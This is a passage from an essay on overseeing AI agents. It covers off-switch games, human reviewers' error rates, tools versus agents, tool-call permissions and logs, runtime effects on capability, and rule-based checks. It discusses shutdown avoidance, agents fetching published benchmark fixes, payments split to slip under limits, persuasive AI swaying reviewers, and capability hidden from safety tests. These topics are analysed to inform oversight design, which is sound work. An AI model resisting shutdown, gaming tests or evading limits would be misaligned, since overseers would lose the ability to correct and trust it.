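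The two kinds of reviewing error also have different effects. Let f be the share of good actions the reviewer rejects and g the share of bad actions the reviewer approves. With the original numbers, deferring gives a better result than acting without review if 9f + 2g < 2. A reviewer who approves everything has f = 0 and g = 1, which gives the same result as no review but uses the reviewer's time. If a reviewer catches every bad action but rejects more than 22% of the good ones, the result is worse than with no review.

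The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It shows that a robot sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, because each has information the other lacks. An agent is often in this position when it has read hundreds of documents and its user has read only the summary.

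### How well people judge proposals

Experiments on human-AI teams suggest that the reviewer's error rate is often too high. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

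Combining people and AI improved on people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People seem better at deciding when to overrule an AI if they are good at the task.

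Most of these experiments involved choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, made up about a tenth of the results and showed a small gain that could be due to chance. The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy. A company might reasonably accept slightly worse average decisions, but only if its reviewers actually stop the rare payment that would ruin it.

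Doctors showed a similar pattern with a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases, with half randomly assigned to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to good advice was not enough for the physicians to benefit from it. However, the model working alone used prompts the researchers had written carefully, while the physicians had no special training in using it.

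Reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes, so the cases where the AI is wrong matter more for safety than average scores. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These were trained people looking directly at the mammograms, so it seems optimistic to expect much better from an office worker who sees only a recommendation.

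People watch automation less closely after it has worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulator while an automated system managed the engines. The volunteers detected about a third of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable, and about 82% when its reliability varied. They had little trouble detecting failures when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that the other tasks drew their attention away. This is relevant to agents because most people who approve an agent's requests are also doing something else.

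Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how these effects change as automation takes on more of the job. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A service that recommends one payment is selecting an action, while one that sets out the evidence for and against paying is only analysing information. The second kind takes the clerk longer to use, which loses some of the benefit of automation.

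Data from real agents are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and it has since let software handle some of those requests. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or they may be reviewing them carefully and approving 93% because 93% are fine. To tell these apart, someone would have to plant bad requests and count how many are approved.

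*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) also found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in code, but it is no longer a bounded service.

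Tired or distracted reviewers miss errors they could have caught, and a persuasive system could also make a bad proposal look good. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system without the power to act can still shape what people do by influencing their beliefs, options and priorities. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers in real donations. The systems in the study were given the task of persuading people, so the results don't show how often an ordinary adviser would manipulate anyone, but they do mean that a clerk's own judgment may be poor protection if one does.

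Errors in advice can also add up across many users, because a bias in a popular service affects every company that follows its recommendations, whereas a clerk with the same bias affects only one.

### Whether agents will outcompete services

Even a service with excellent reviewers would matter little if everyone preferred an agent, and Gwern argues that most people eventually will. The first reason Gwern gives is speed. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can save only the time that step takes. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an instantaneous algorithm can at most double the system's speed, while a competitor without human approval has no such limit. The reviewer's share of the delay also grows as the AI gets faster.

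Gwern's other example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. We would expect this from the table above, since only the computers improved.

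Drexler accepts part of the argument, and expects competition to push people to hand fast "tactical" decisions to machines, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person under pressure could choose quickly from those options, or approve in advance how the system should respond to an emergency. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades to plan but allows a very fast response. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits.

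The arithmetic supports Drexler for large, slow decisions. If a merger takes six months to negotiate, a day spent reviewing the AI's advice adds less than 1%. But if the system prepares an invoice in one minute and a clerk takes two to check it, checking accounts for two-thirds of the time. A lot of office work consists of small decisions like this, which are neither urgent nor important enough for a manager to consider one by one. His distinction gives less reason to expect people to stay involved in those, even though thousands of them can matter as much as one strategic choice.

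Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, when to stop and where to use its computation. In medical trials, for example, an adaptive design can sometimes reach a conclusion with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. Like the inequality for readable interfaces, this proof doesn't establish how large the difference is. As Gwern acknowledges, it also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

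Drexler separates learning from the product people use. A developer could let a system explore and experiment in training, then sell a fixed version that only gives advice. Similarly, he distinguishes between people who participate in AI research, people who guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, and people who monitor it for danger. Only participation has to slow the research down. Separating learning from the product answers much of the argument about learning if developers can do the exploring in simulations or laboratories, but less of it if the system has to learn from the consequences of its actions in the real world.

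Gwern seems to be right so far about what companies will choose to build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down. Banks already require a second signature on large payments, even though it takes more time, so competition doesn't always eliminate human approval. It may do so where each company benefits from speed while other people bear most of the risk.

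A good tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. If a company asked how to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday, an honest service might well advise the company to let it make the payments. The system could give this advice without wanting power. A rule against such plans would prevent this, but the company might then have to give up the most efficient option.

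### Whether tasks and risks divide

The services model also depends on people being able to split large jobs into parts that they understand. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson collects several objections to this idea. AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that many complex tasks "don't easily decompose into separable subtasks". He also argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. If every module must also have a role that people can understand, he expects the whole system to be very uncompetitive. Another critic, Rohin Shah, adds that systems trained end to end have tended to overtake structured ones, so he expects services to come first and a single agent to outperform them later.

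Some tasks, such as writing a long book, are hard to divide among separate services. An author can give the research to one assistant and the index to another, but someone has to keep the whole argument in mind while writing each chapter. Drexler would presumably call that another service, since he includes coordinating other services among the tasks that AI can perform. He also says that designers should decide how far to integrate components according to what is convenient, bearing in mind that separate parts make faults easier to find. This lets him accommodate tasks that don't split well, but the more of the job a coordinating service does, the more it resembles the single agent that the model was meant to avoid.

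Hanson is more sympathetic to Drexler. He compares the question to why companies make some things themselves and buy others. They tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination or when a contract would be hard to write, and otherwise smaller firms are often more efficient. Marx expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, and Hanson thinks that people who expect one giant AI may be making a similar mistake. The comparison helps identify which tasks should be hard to separate, but it is weaker evidence about how many such tasks there will be, because one trained model can copy skills across tasks far more easily than a firm can hire and train new staff.

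*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The critic had got the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Instead, the translator, the coder and the financial adviser may all be the same network with different instructions. Drexler's division into roles still applies, but a system given a narrow role may now have broad abilities.

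Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a related objection. If people split AI into separate services, he expects that either the services will lack what makes general intelligence powerful and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough of it to raise the whole alignment problem of how to make a system reliably pursue what people intend. He also worries that someone will build a dangerous general system before the safer services can do anything to prevent it. He presents this as a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler and warns that he may have misunderstood Drexler's actual view.

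Drexler's report differs from that version because it doesn't rely on keeping each service weak. A very capable service could still have a bounded task, limited information and a limited budget. Other services could check its work, and he argues that deceptive collusion between them would require peculiar and fragile conditions. But he agrees that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it. He hopes that advanced services will already exist by then and help people control those agents.

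These checks therefore help more when they are independent, and shared foundation models make independence less likely. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposals a planner makes are dangerous. A separately developed critic might miss one of them. If the critic is the same model with a different prompt, it may share the planner's blind spots and miss eight. Those eight then reach a person who has learned from long experience that the system is nearly always right.

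## The tool-call boundary: permissions, formats and logs

In a modular agent, ordinary software does most of the checking that a clerk does in a bounded service. Unlike a clerk, it doesn't get tired or become less careful after a long run of good proposals. But it can only apply the rules somebody wrote, and only to the information it receives.

### One payment, step by step

Most modular agents follow the loop that ReAct introduced in 2022, in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Nowaczyk (2025) explains in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that this lets the model fetch evidence instead of fabricating it and leaves a record people can audit. The loop can also run out of control if nothing outside the model limits it.

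Suppose the invoice agent has matched an invoice to an order and a delivery. The model then writes a call to a payment tool, usually in JSON, a notation for labelled fields. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. An overseer can influence this step by changing the instructions or removing a tool from the list given to the model.

The runtime parses the call and checks it against a schema, which specifies the fields a call must have and the values each can take. A schema can require a positive amount and a supplier number of the right length. The check won't catch a model entering 1,840 when the amount on the invoice is 1,480, unless someone adds a rule that compares the two. If the call fails the check, the runtime can return an error so that the model can correct the call, or it can stop.

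The runtime also enforces permissions. It might allow payments under $5,000 to approved suppliers and hold larger ones for the manager, who can lower that limit in a minute without retraining anything. Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool the narrowest permission that lets it do its job, to limit the consequences of a mistake in the model's reasoning. In his example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent can read sensors and run simulations, but the only command it can send the vehicle is a capped, reversible reduction in power. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, it sends no command and passes the case to a person.

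The runtime then executes the call, often inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an action can reach. These limits apply whatever the model is trying to do. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs of a coding test because the agents had web access and, in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, fetched the published fix. They then blocked the network. Payments need a different precaution, because the runtime may resend a request if the bank's reply gets lost. Giving each payment a unique key lets the bank recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

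The runtime also writes a log. This entry is invented, but it has the usual parts:

```
run 0412, step 17, 14:02:11
call        pay_invoice(supplier="S-2087", invoice="INV-5531", amount=1840.00)
format      valid
permission  allowed by rule 6: approved supplier, amount under $5,000
result      paid, bank reference 77-31094
```

An overseer can use such entries to trace a wrong payment to its source, or set an alarm for unusual ones.

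Finally, the runtime adds the result to the model's input as text, and an overseer can decide how much of it the model sees. The model may still misread it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about JSON tool results, and accuracy stayed well below 90% even under the most lenient scoring. Keeping trusted instructions apart from untrusted data helps protect against hostile input but makes the agent less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this loss tends to shrink as models become more capable.

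### What the log leaves out

The sample entry shows what the agent did and which rule allowed it, but not why the agent did it. Suppose the agent pays a $9,000 invoice as two payments of $4,500, each below the limit. The supplier may have asked for instalments, or the model may have learned that smaller payments go through faster. The log entries would be identical in both cases. A limit on each supplier's daily total would catch the split, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and it would also delay instalments that a supplier had requested. The model's written reasoning might state a reason, but not necessarily the real one.

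A valid call also doesn't prove that the action was right. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can produce exactly the call a test expects even when nobody authorised the action and it doesn't achieve what the user wanted. Omissions are even harder to see, because an invoice the agent overlooked leaves no entry in the log. An auditor can find it only by comparing the log with a separate list of the invoices that arrived.

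How much a log contains is partly a design choice. *AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) lists eleven jobs that a coding agent's runtime should do and the record that each should leave. Besides tool calls and permissions, the records cover what project material the model saw, how it diagnosed each failure and where a person helped. If someone tells the agent which file to look at and the log omits this, the success looks like the agent's own.

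Zhong and Zhu tried four levels of runtime on one coding task. The most basic level left only the finished code change, while the fullest also left a reproduction of the bug, a diagnosis and a check of each requirement. This shows that a runtime can produce much better evidence, but it doesn't show that overseers catch more mistakes with it.

### Rigid formats and free text

All of these checks depend on the model writing in a format that software can parse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned considerably less accurately when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. Stricter formats reduced accuracy more, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

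In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) repeated the comparison on ten newer models. They define the tax as performance in free text minus performance in the required format, and they measured it for four formats on maths, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Asking for a format lowered the average reasoning score of each of the six open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download) by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Among the four commercial models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

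Many researchers had blamed the software that enforces the format. At each step, this software removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x, and V is the total probability of all the valid tokens, the new probability is

p′(x) = p(x)/V if x is valid, and 0 otherwise

Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average in the open-weight models, compared with 1.6 for enforcing it. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. Enforcement could plausibly damage reasoning because it can make a model continue from an opening it would almost never have chosen. For example, if a model would start its answer with "The" 90% of the time and with an opening brace 2% of the time, a format that allows only the brace raises the brace's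 probability to 100%.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that JSON reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%, whereas Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on maths. The results probably differ because Fan's form was much longer. It required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and many answers reached the length limit before they were complete. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%. The large drop is therefore better evidence about long forms and tight length limits than about JSON in general.

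Length limits don't fully explain the drop, since GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as high. Fan thinks formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not near that limit, and it scored about 89% in either format. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, which fits Fan's view, but the difference is only seven answers out of 133.

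In Fan's test most relevant to agents, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, because it filled in the call without working anything out first. Reasoning before formatting matters in newer models too. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle and then answered in different formats. All six scored highest with enforced JSON, and the best model got 91.6%, compared with 86.8% in unconstrained plain text. A strict payment form should therefore do little harm to the invoice agent's accuracy, provided the runtime lets the model think before filling it in, as the ReAct loop already does.

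### Structured calls and code

A typical JSON call requests one operation, so an agent with 50 invoices to pay has to write 50 calls. The model can instead write a short program that makes all 50 calls. CodeAct, a 2024 system that works this way, reported up to 20% higher success on tasks that use several tools, with 30% fewer turns.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON, using 309 tasks and 14 models, the newest from July 2026. Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of the models. Two of the GPT-5.6 models gained 10.6 points each with code, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same both ways. Many of the smaller gains are within the margin of error. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points with code. These three models wrote the characters `\n` where their programs needed an actual line break,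 so any program longer than one line failed to run.

Code had a clearer advantage with many operations at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a task needed about 70 of them, but it made all 100 calls when it could use a program. The tools in this test only recorded the arguments they received, so the test measured how well models write requests. It did not cover what happens when, for example, the 30th of 50 payments fails and the program has no instructions for handling the failure.

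*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared tool calls written as code with ordinary calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens on three open models. It also raised success by 13 points on one model and 19 on another, but the third model's gain of 2.5 points could be chance. Code also seems to help models read the results. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, 13 of the 15 models did better overall when they wrote a program to extract the answer, although 10 did better without one when they only had to look something up.

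A program puts a whole sequence of payments on one page, including the conditions for making each one, which an overseer may find easier to follow than 50 separate log entries. But the runtime can't always predict what a program will do, since the number of payments may depend on a file the program hasn't opened yet, so checking the program once before it runs is not enough. The runtime has to check and log each payment as the program requests it, and the sandbox has to block every other route to the bank. Under those two conditions, the company keeps the same control over each payment as it has with JSON calls.

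### Specialised commands and a plain shell

Designers of coding agents face a similar choice. An agent can work through a shell, which runs typed commands and can do almost anything on a computer, or through a few specialised commands, such as one for searching files and one for editing them. SWE-agent popularised specialised commands in 2024. According to Zhu and Cai, it solved 12.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-agent as the first experimental demonstration that a better interface could substantially improve results with the same model.

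With newer models, the choice of runtime often makes little difference to success. Liu and Han provide the most careful comparison, because they also reran the same model in the same runtime to see how much scores vary by chance. They tested seven models in three runtimes: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, and Claude Code and OpenCode, which add specialised file tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. Across four models on a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. On that set, Liu and Han made twelve comparisons between two runtimes on the same model, and could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of them. Changing the runtime altered the outcome of about 13% of the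 hardest tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same system.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than the plain shell on the hardest tasks. The three products also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of commands. Liu and Han cite a narrower study that varied such features inside one simple runtime and also found that capable models do as well with only a shell, at lower cost.

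The choice of runtime can affect token use much more than success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success differed by 0 to 8 points between runtimes, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. They add that turns in which the agent does nothing also keep its supervisor waiting.

If a capable model codes about as well with a shell as with specialised tools, developers can choose between them based on cost and oversight. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shell returns a lot of readable evidence, such as error messages, test results and lists of changed lines. The same shell can install programs, use passwords and reach other machines. A permission rule that names the tool is little use, because reading a file and deleting it both go through the shell. The overseer needs rules about particular commands,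 or a sandbox strict enough that most commands can do no harm. A specialised edit command is easier to govern, since the runtime can read the file name from a field and check it against a list.

### Small changes and hidden capability

Prompt details that carry no meaning can affect performance. FormatSpread, a method Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the scores could differ by as much as 76 points.

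In a later study, *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong if they were phrased differently. They conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than people had thought.

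This is more reassuring for people comparing models than for people building agents, because a runtime's parser can be just as rigid as those scoring methods. If it rejects a correct payment request for being in the wrong format, the payment still fails. In Patel and colleagues' test, faulty line breaks reduced GPT-4o's score from 81.9% to 55.0%, and a runtime that repaired them would probably have recovered much of the loss. Enforcing a format can also sharply reduce performance. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano gained 2 points on maths with enforced JSON but lost 59 with enforced XML, a similar notation.

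*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this dependence wrapper sensitivity, and its concern that a small fix could release untested ability follows directly. Let C(M, H) be how well model M performs a task in runtime H. A safety test measures C(M, H_test), whereas the ability that matters is the most anyone could get from the model with a runtime they might realistically build. The hidden capability is then

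max C(M, H) over realistic H − C(M, H_test)

Nobody can calculate the first term, because that would require trying every runtime. Finding a better runtime only raises the known minimum. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may therefore lack the skill, or the test's runtime may have prevented the model from using it.

The gap can be very large when a test connects the model poorly. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same runtime scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a difficult coding benchmark in a standard runtime and 55.4% in Claude Code.

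But most changes to a runtime probably don't unlock hidden capability. Popular coding runtimes issue more than two updates a day, and in another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 successive releases of one runtime brought no significant gain with a fixed model while nearly doubling its token use. Most of these measurements come from coding, where runtimes have had years of engineering. Hidden capability is therefore a greater worry when the test runtime is crude or when the agent is doing work that developers have only recently begun to support.

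Small tests could also easily miss an important change. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and that detecting a five-point difference 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks. Tests of dangerous skills would need to be at least as large to detect similar changes, and good tasks of that kind are expensive to write.

Runtimes also affect whether models follow rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one Qwen model handled 93.6% of 156 banking cases correctly when the runtime included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. A DeepSeek model showed no detectable difference. A company that tested compliance in one runtime and then moved the policy into a searchable database could lose some of that compliance, even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

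Testing the same model in several runtimes would help, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends. It measured how closely model rankings matched across runtimes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and found values from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on another benchmark. But more support from the runtime doesn't always give a better test of the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows that weak and strong models get the same score if the runtime performs every critical step. To find out what a model can do, a tester needs at least one runtime that supports it well and one that leaves the important decisions to it.

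Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on records from one runtime can lose up to 29 points in another, so a test in an unfamiliar runtime may badly underestimate a model's ability.

The invoice company should repeat its tests when the runtime changes, even if the model and the permissions stay the same. If an update replaces the message "call failed" with one that names the missing field, the agent may complete hundreds of payments that it used to leave for the clerk. Each would be within the rules, but the company may have set its limits assuming that the clerk would see these payments.

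## Plans, memory and stopping rules: written in code or learned

Permission rules apply to one action at a time. Designers also have to choose whether code or the model determines what the agent does first, what it keeps in memory and when it stops. Two invoice agents with identical permissions may therefore differ greatly in how predictable they are.

### Three ways to order the steps

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, and the code calls the model only for some of them. In one that pays invoices, for example, code fetches the next invoice, the model reads off the amount and order number, and code looks up the order and the delivery and pays if everything matches. Anyone who can read the code can list every path an invoice might take before the first one arrives. To correct a mistake, the programmer edits a line, which changes how every later invoice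 is handled. But if a supplier sends a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, and nobody wrote a branch for credit notes, the workflow may reject the document or, worse, pay it as a bill.

A symbolic planner leaves the order open but restricts which orders are possible. The programmer describes each action a by the facts that must hold beforehand, pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If s is the set of facts that hold now, the planner allows the action only if s contains everything in pre(a), and the facts afterwards are

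s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is valid if each action's conditions hold when its turn comes and the final set of facts includes the goal. Software can check the model's whole plan this way before running any of it. If the model proposes to pay an invoice before matching the delivery, the checker rejects the plan and reports the unmet condition, and the model can add the missing step. An overseer can inspect the action definitions and each proposed plan, and can restrict the system further by adding a condition to an action. None of the definitions covers credit notes, so no valid plan can handle one and the case goes to the clerk. The check relies on the recorded facts, so if the model misreads a delivery note and the runtime wrongly records the goods as delivered, the payment passes.

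The remaining option is to let the model choose each step as it goes, as in the ReAct loop. Before a run, an overseer can inspect only the instructions, tools and permissions. People correct the agent by rewriting its instructions, which may not work every time, or by retraining it. If the agent receives a credit note, it may well deduct it from the next payment, since its training data covered credit notes. It might also invent a procedure that the company's accountants would not accept.

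Symbolic control of this kind is much older than language models. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) complains that current talk of "agentic AI" overlooks decades of research on agents, from simple ones that match conditions to actions to belief-desire-intention agents, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people commit to plans. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Programmers typically wrote a library of plans, each with a trigger and conditions. The agent picked one that fitted and kept to it until it succeeded, failed or no longer made sense, and people could read even the rule for giving up. The weakness was that somebody had to write every plan. A language model can supply the missing ones, which is a good reason to combine it with this kind of agent.

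### A fixed workflow for software repair

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known evidence for fixed workflows, presents a system for fixing software bugs. Its code always runs the same three stages, so the model never decides what to do next. The model first narrows the problem down from files to functions to lines, then writes many candidate patches. Finally, the system runs tests and picks a patch by voting among the candidates.

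Agentless runs its steps in a fixed order. It solved 32% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at about $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, in which the model chooses every command, solved about 18% and cost more. This surprised people who had assumed that giving the model more freedom would improve results. The fixed order may not explain the whole gap, however, because Agentless also votes among many patches, which can raise the score by itself.

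The benchmark also has flaws. Xia and colleagues read the tasks and found that some bug reports contained the exact fix, while others were misleading or left out necessary information. Liu and Han found that agents with web access sometimes look up the fixes, which are public.

Other results from the same period also supported putting structure outside the model. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite in an early runtime that retrieved relevant code for it, and 28.3% in CodeR, which follows task graphs its developers wrote beforehand. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that the runtime changes what a fixed model can do.

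Stronger models seem to need much less of this help. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well with only a shell as in two fuller runtimes. All three runtimes let the model choose its steps, so the tests don't compare workflows with agents. But the result suggests that the weaknesses Agentless compensated for, such as losing track of a long task, have become less important in coding.

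Structure may still help with less familiar work, but the evidence is thin. Gertler and colleagues describe a comparison in which one model received the same prompt in two setups. Working as a single agent, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. In a runtime that divided the work among several agents, it produced a working game in six hours for $200. The second run cost 22 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much dividing the work contributed. Gertler and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile-app tasks in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. Those figures amount to one task and six tasks out of 50, and the two runtimes had unequal computing budgets.

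### Rules that check the model's proposals

Combining a language model with symbolic rules makes sense only if the model makes errors that rules would avoid. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff looked for such errors, starting with an easy case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 had to choose a rescue drone's next action using a written order of priorities. ChatGPT chose correctly in all six situations and Claude in five. In the sixth, Claude kept the drone with an injured civilian, although the instructions gave priority to checking on a newly detected civilian. Claude later summarised the priorities correctly.

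Both models did worse when Winikoff reversed the priorities so that the drone should, in effect, always have explored. In one situation, both still recommended delivering food and water, perhaps because they defaulted to what a sensible rescuer would do. That default is often useful, but companies sometimes have good reasons for odd rules, and ordinary code applies an odd set of priorities as reliably as a sensible one.

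The harder case was τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves airline customers, played by another model, under a policy written in English. Winikoff read 50 runs by Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a 2025 model, and found seven failures. In one, the model cancelled a booking that was more than 24 hours old because it compared the dates but not the times. In another, it changed a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. In a third, it failed to cancel a flight that the customer was entitled to cancel. In two more, it handed the customer to a person unnecessarily, and in the sixth, it cancelled three flights instead of two. In the seventh, the benchmark marked the model wrong for refusing compensation, although the policy seems to support the refusal.

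Winikoff concludes that a separate policy check could easily prevent errors like the first three. This is convincing for the wrongful cancellation and the wrongful change, since software that subtracts one time from another won't mistake 30 hours for 23. But a check that only blocks bad actions cannot help when the model fails to act. The customer with the valid cancellation needed software that worked out what the policy allowed and gave the model the result. Winikoff did not build either kind of check. The 50 runs may also not be typical, because the model passed 86% of them but scored only 71% on the airline tasks overall.

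*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, October 2025) tested a hybrid in a simulation. GPT-4o set the prices and advertising budget of an online shop each week for a year. In the simplest design, the model's decisions took effect directly. A second design added a rule system, the Guardian, that enforced limits such as a minimum profit margin of 15%. If the model proposed to raise the price by 60%, for example, the Guardian cut the increase to the permitted 50%. The full hybrid, Chimera, added a forecasting component. The model made three proposals, checked them against the rules, received a forecast of each one's effect on profit and customer trust, and then chose one.

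Each design ran with a neutral instruction, one that favoured sales volume and one that favoured profit margins:

| Instruction | Model alone | Model with rules | Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Favour volume | −$99,000 | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| Favour margins | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The rules increased profit under all three instructions, so restricting the model did not reduce its capability here. They helped most when the instruction was worst. When told to favour volume, the model without rules broke a limit in 83% of weeks, mostly by pricing too low. With rules, it still proposed deep discounts, and the Guardian kept raising the price to just above the permitted minimum. The shop stayed in business but earned less than half as much as it did with Chimera. Rules that only correct proposals can stop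 a bad plan from being ruinous, but they don't produce a better plan.

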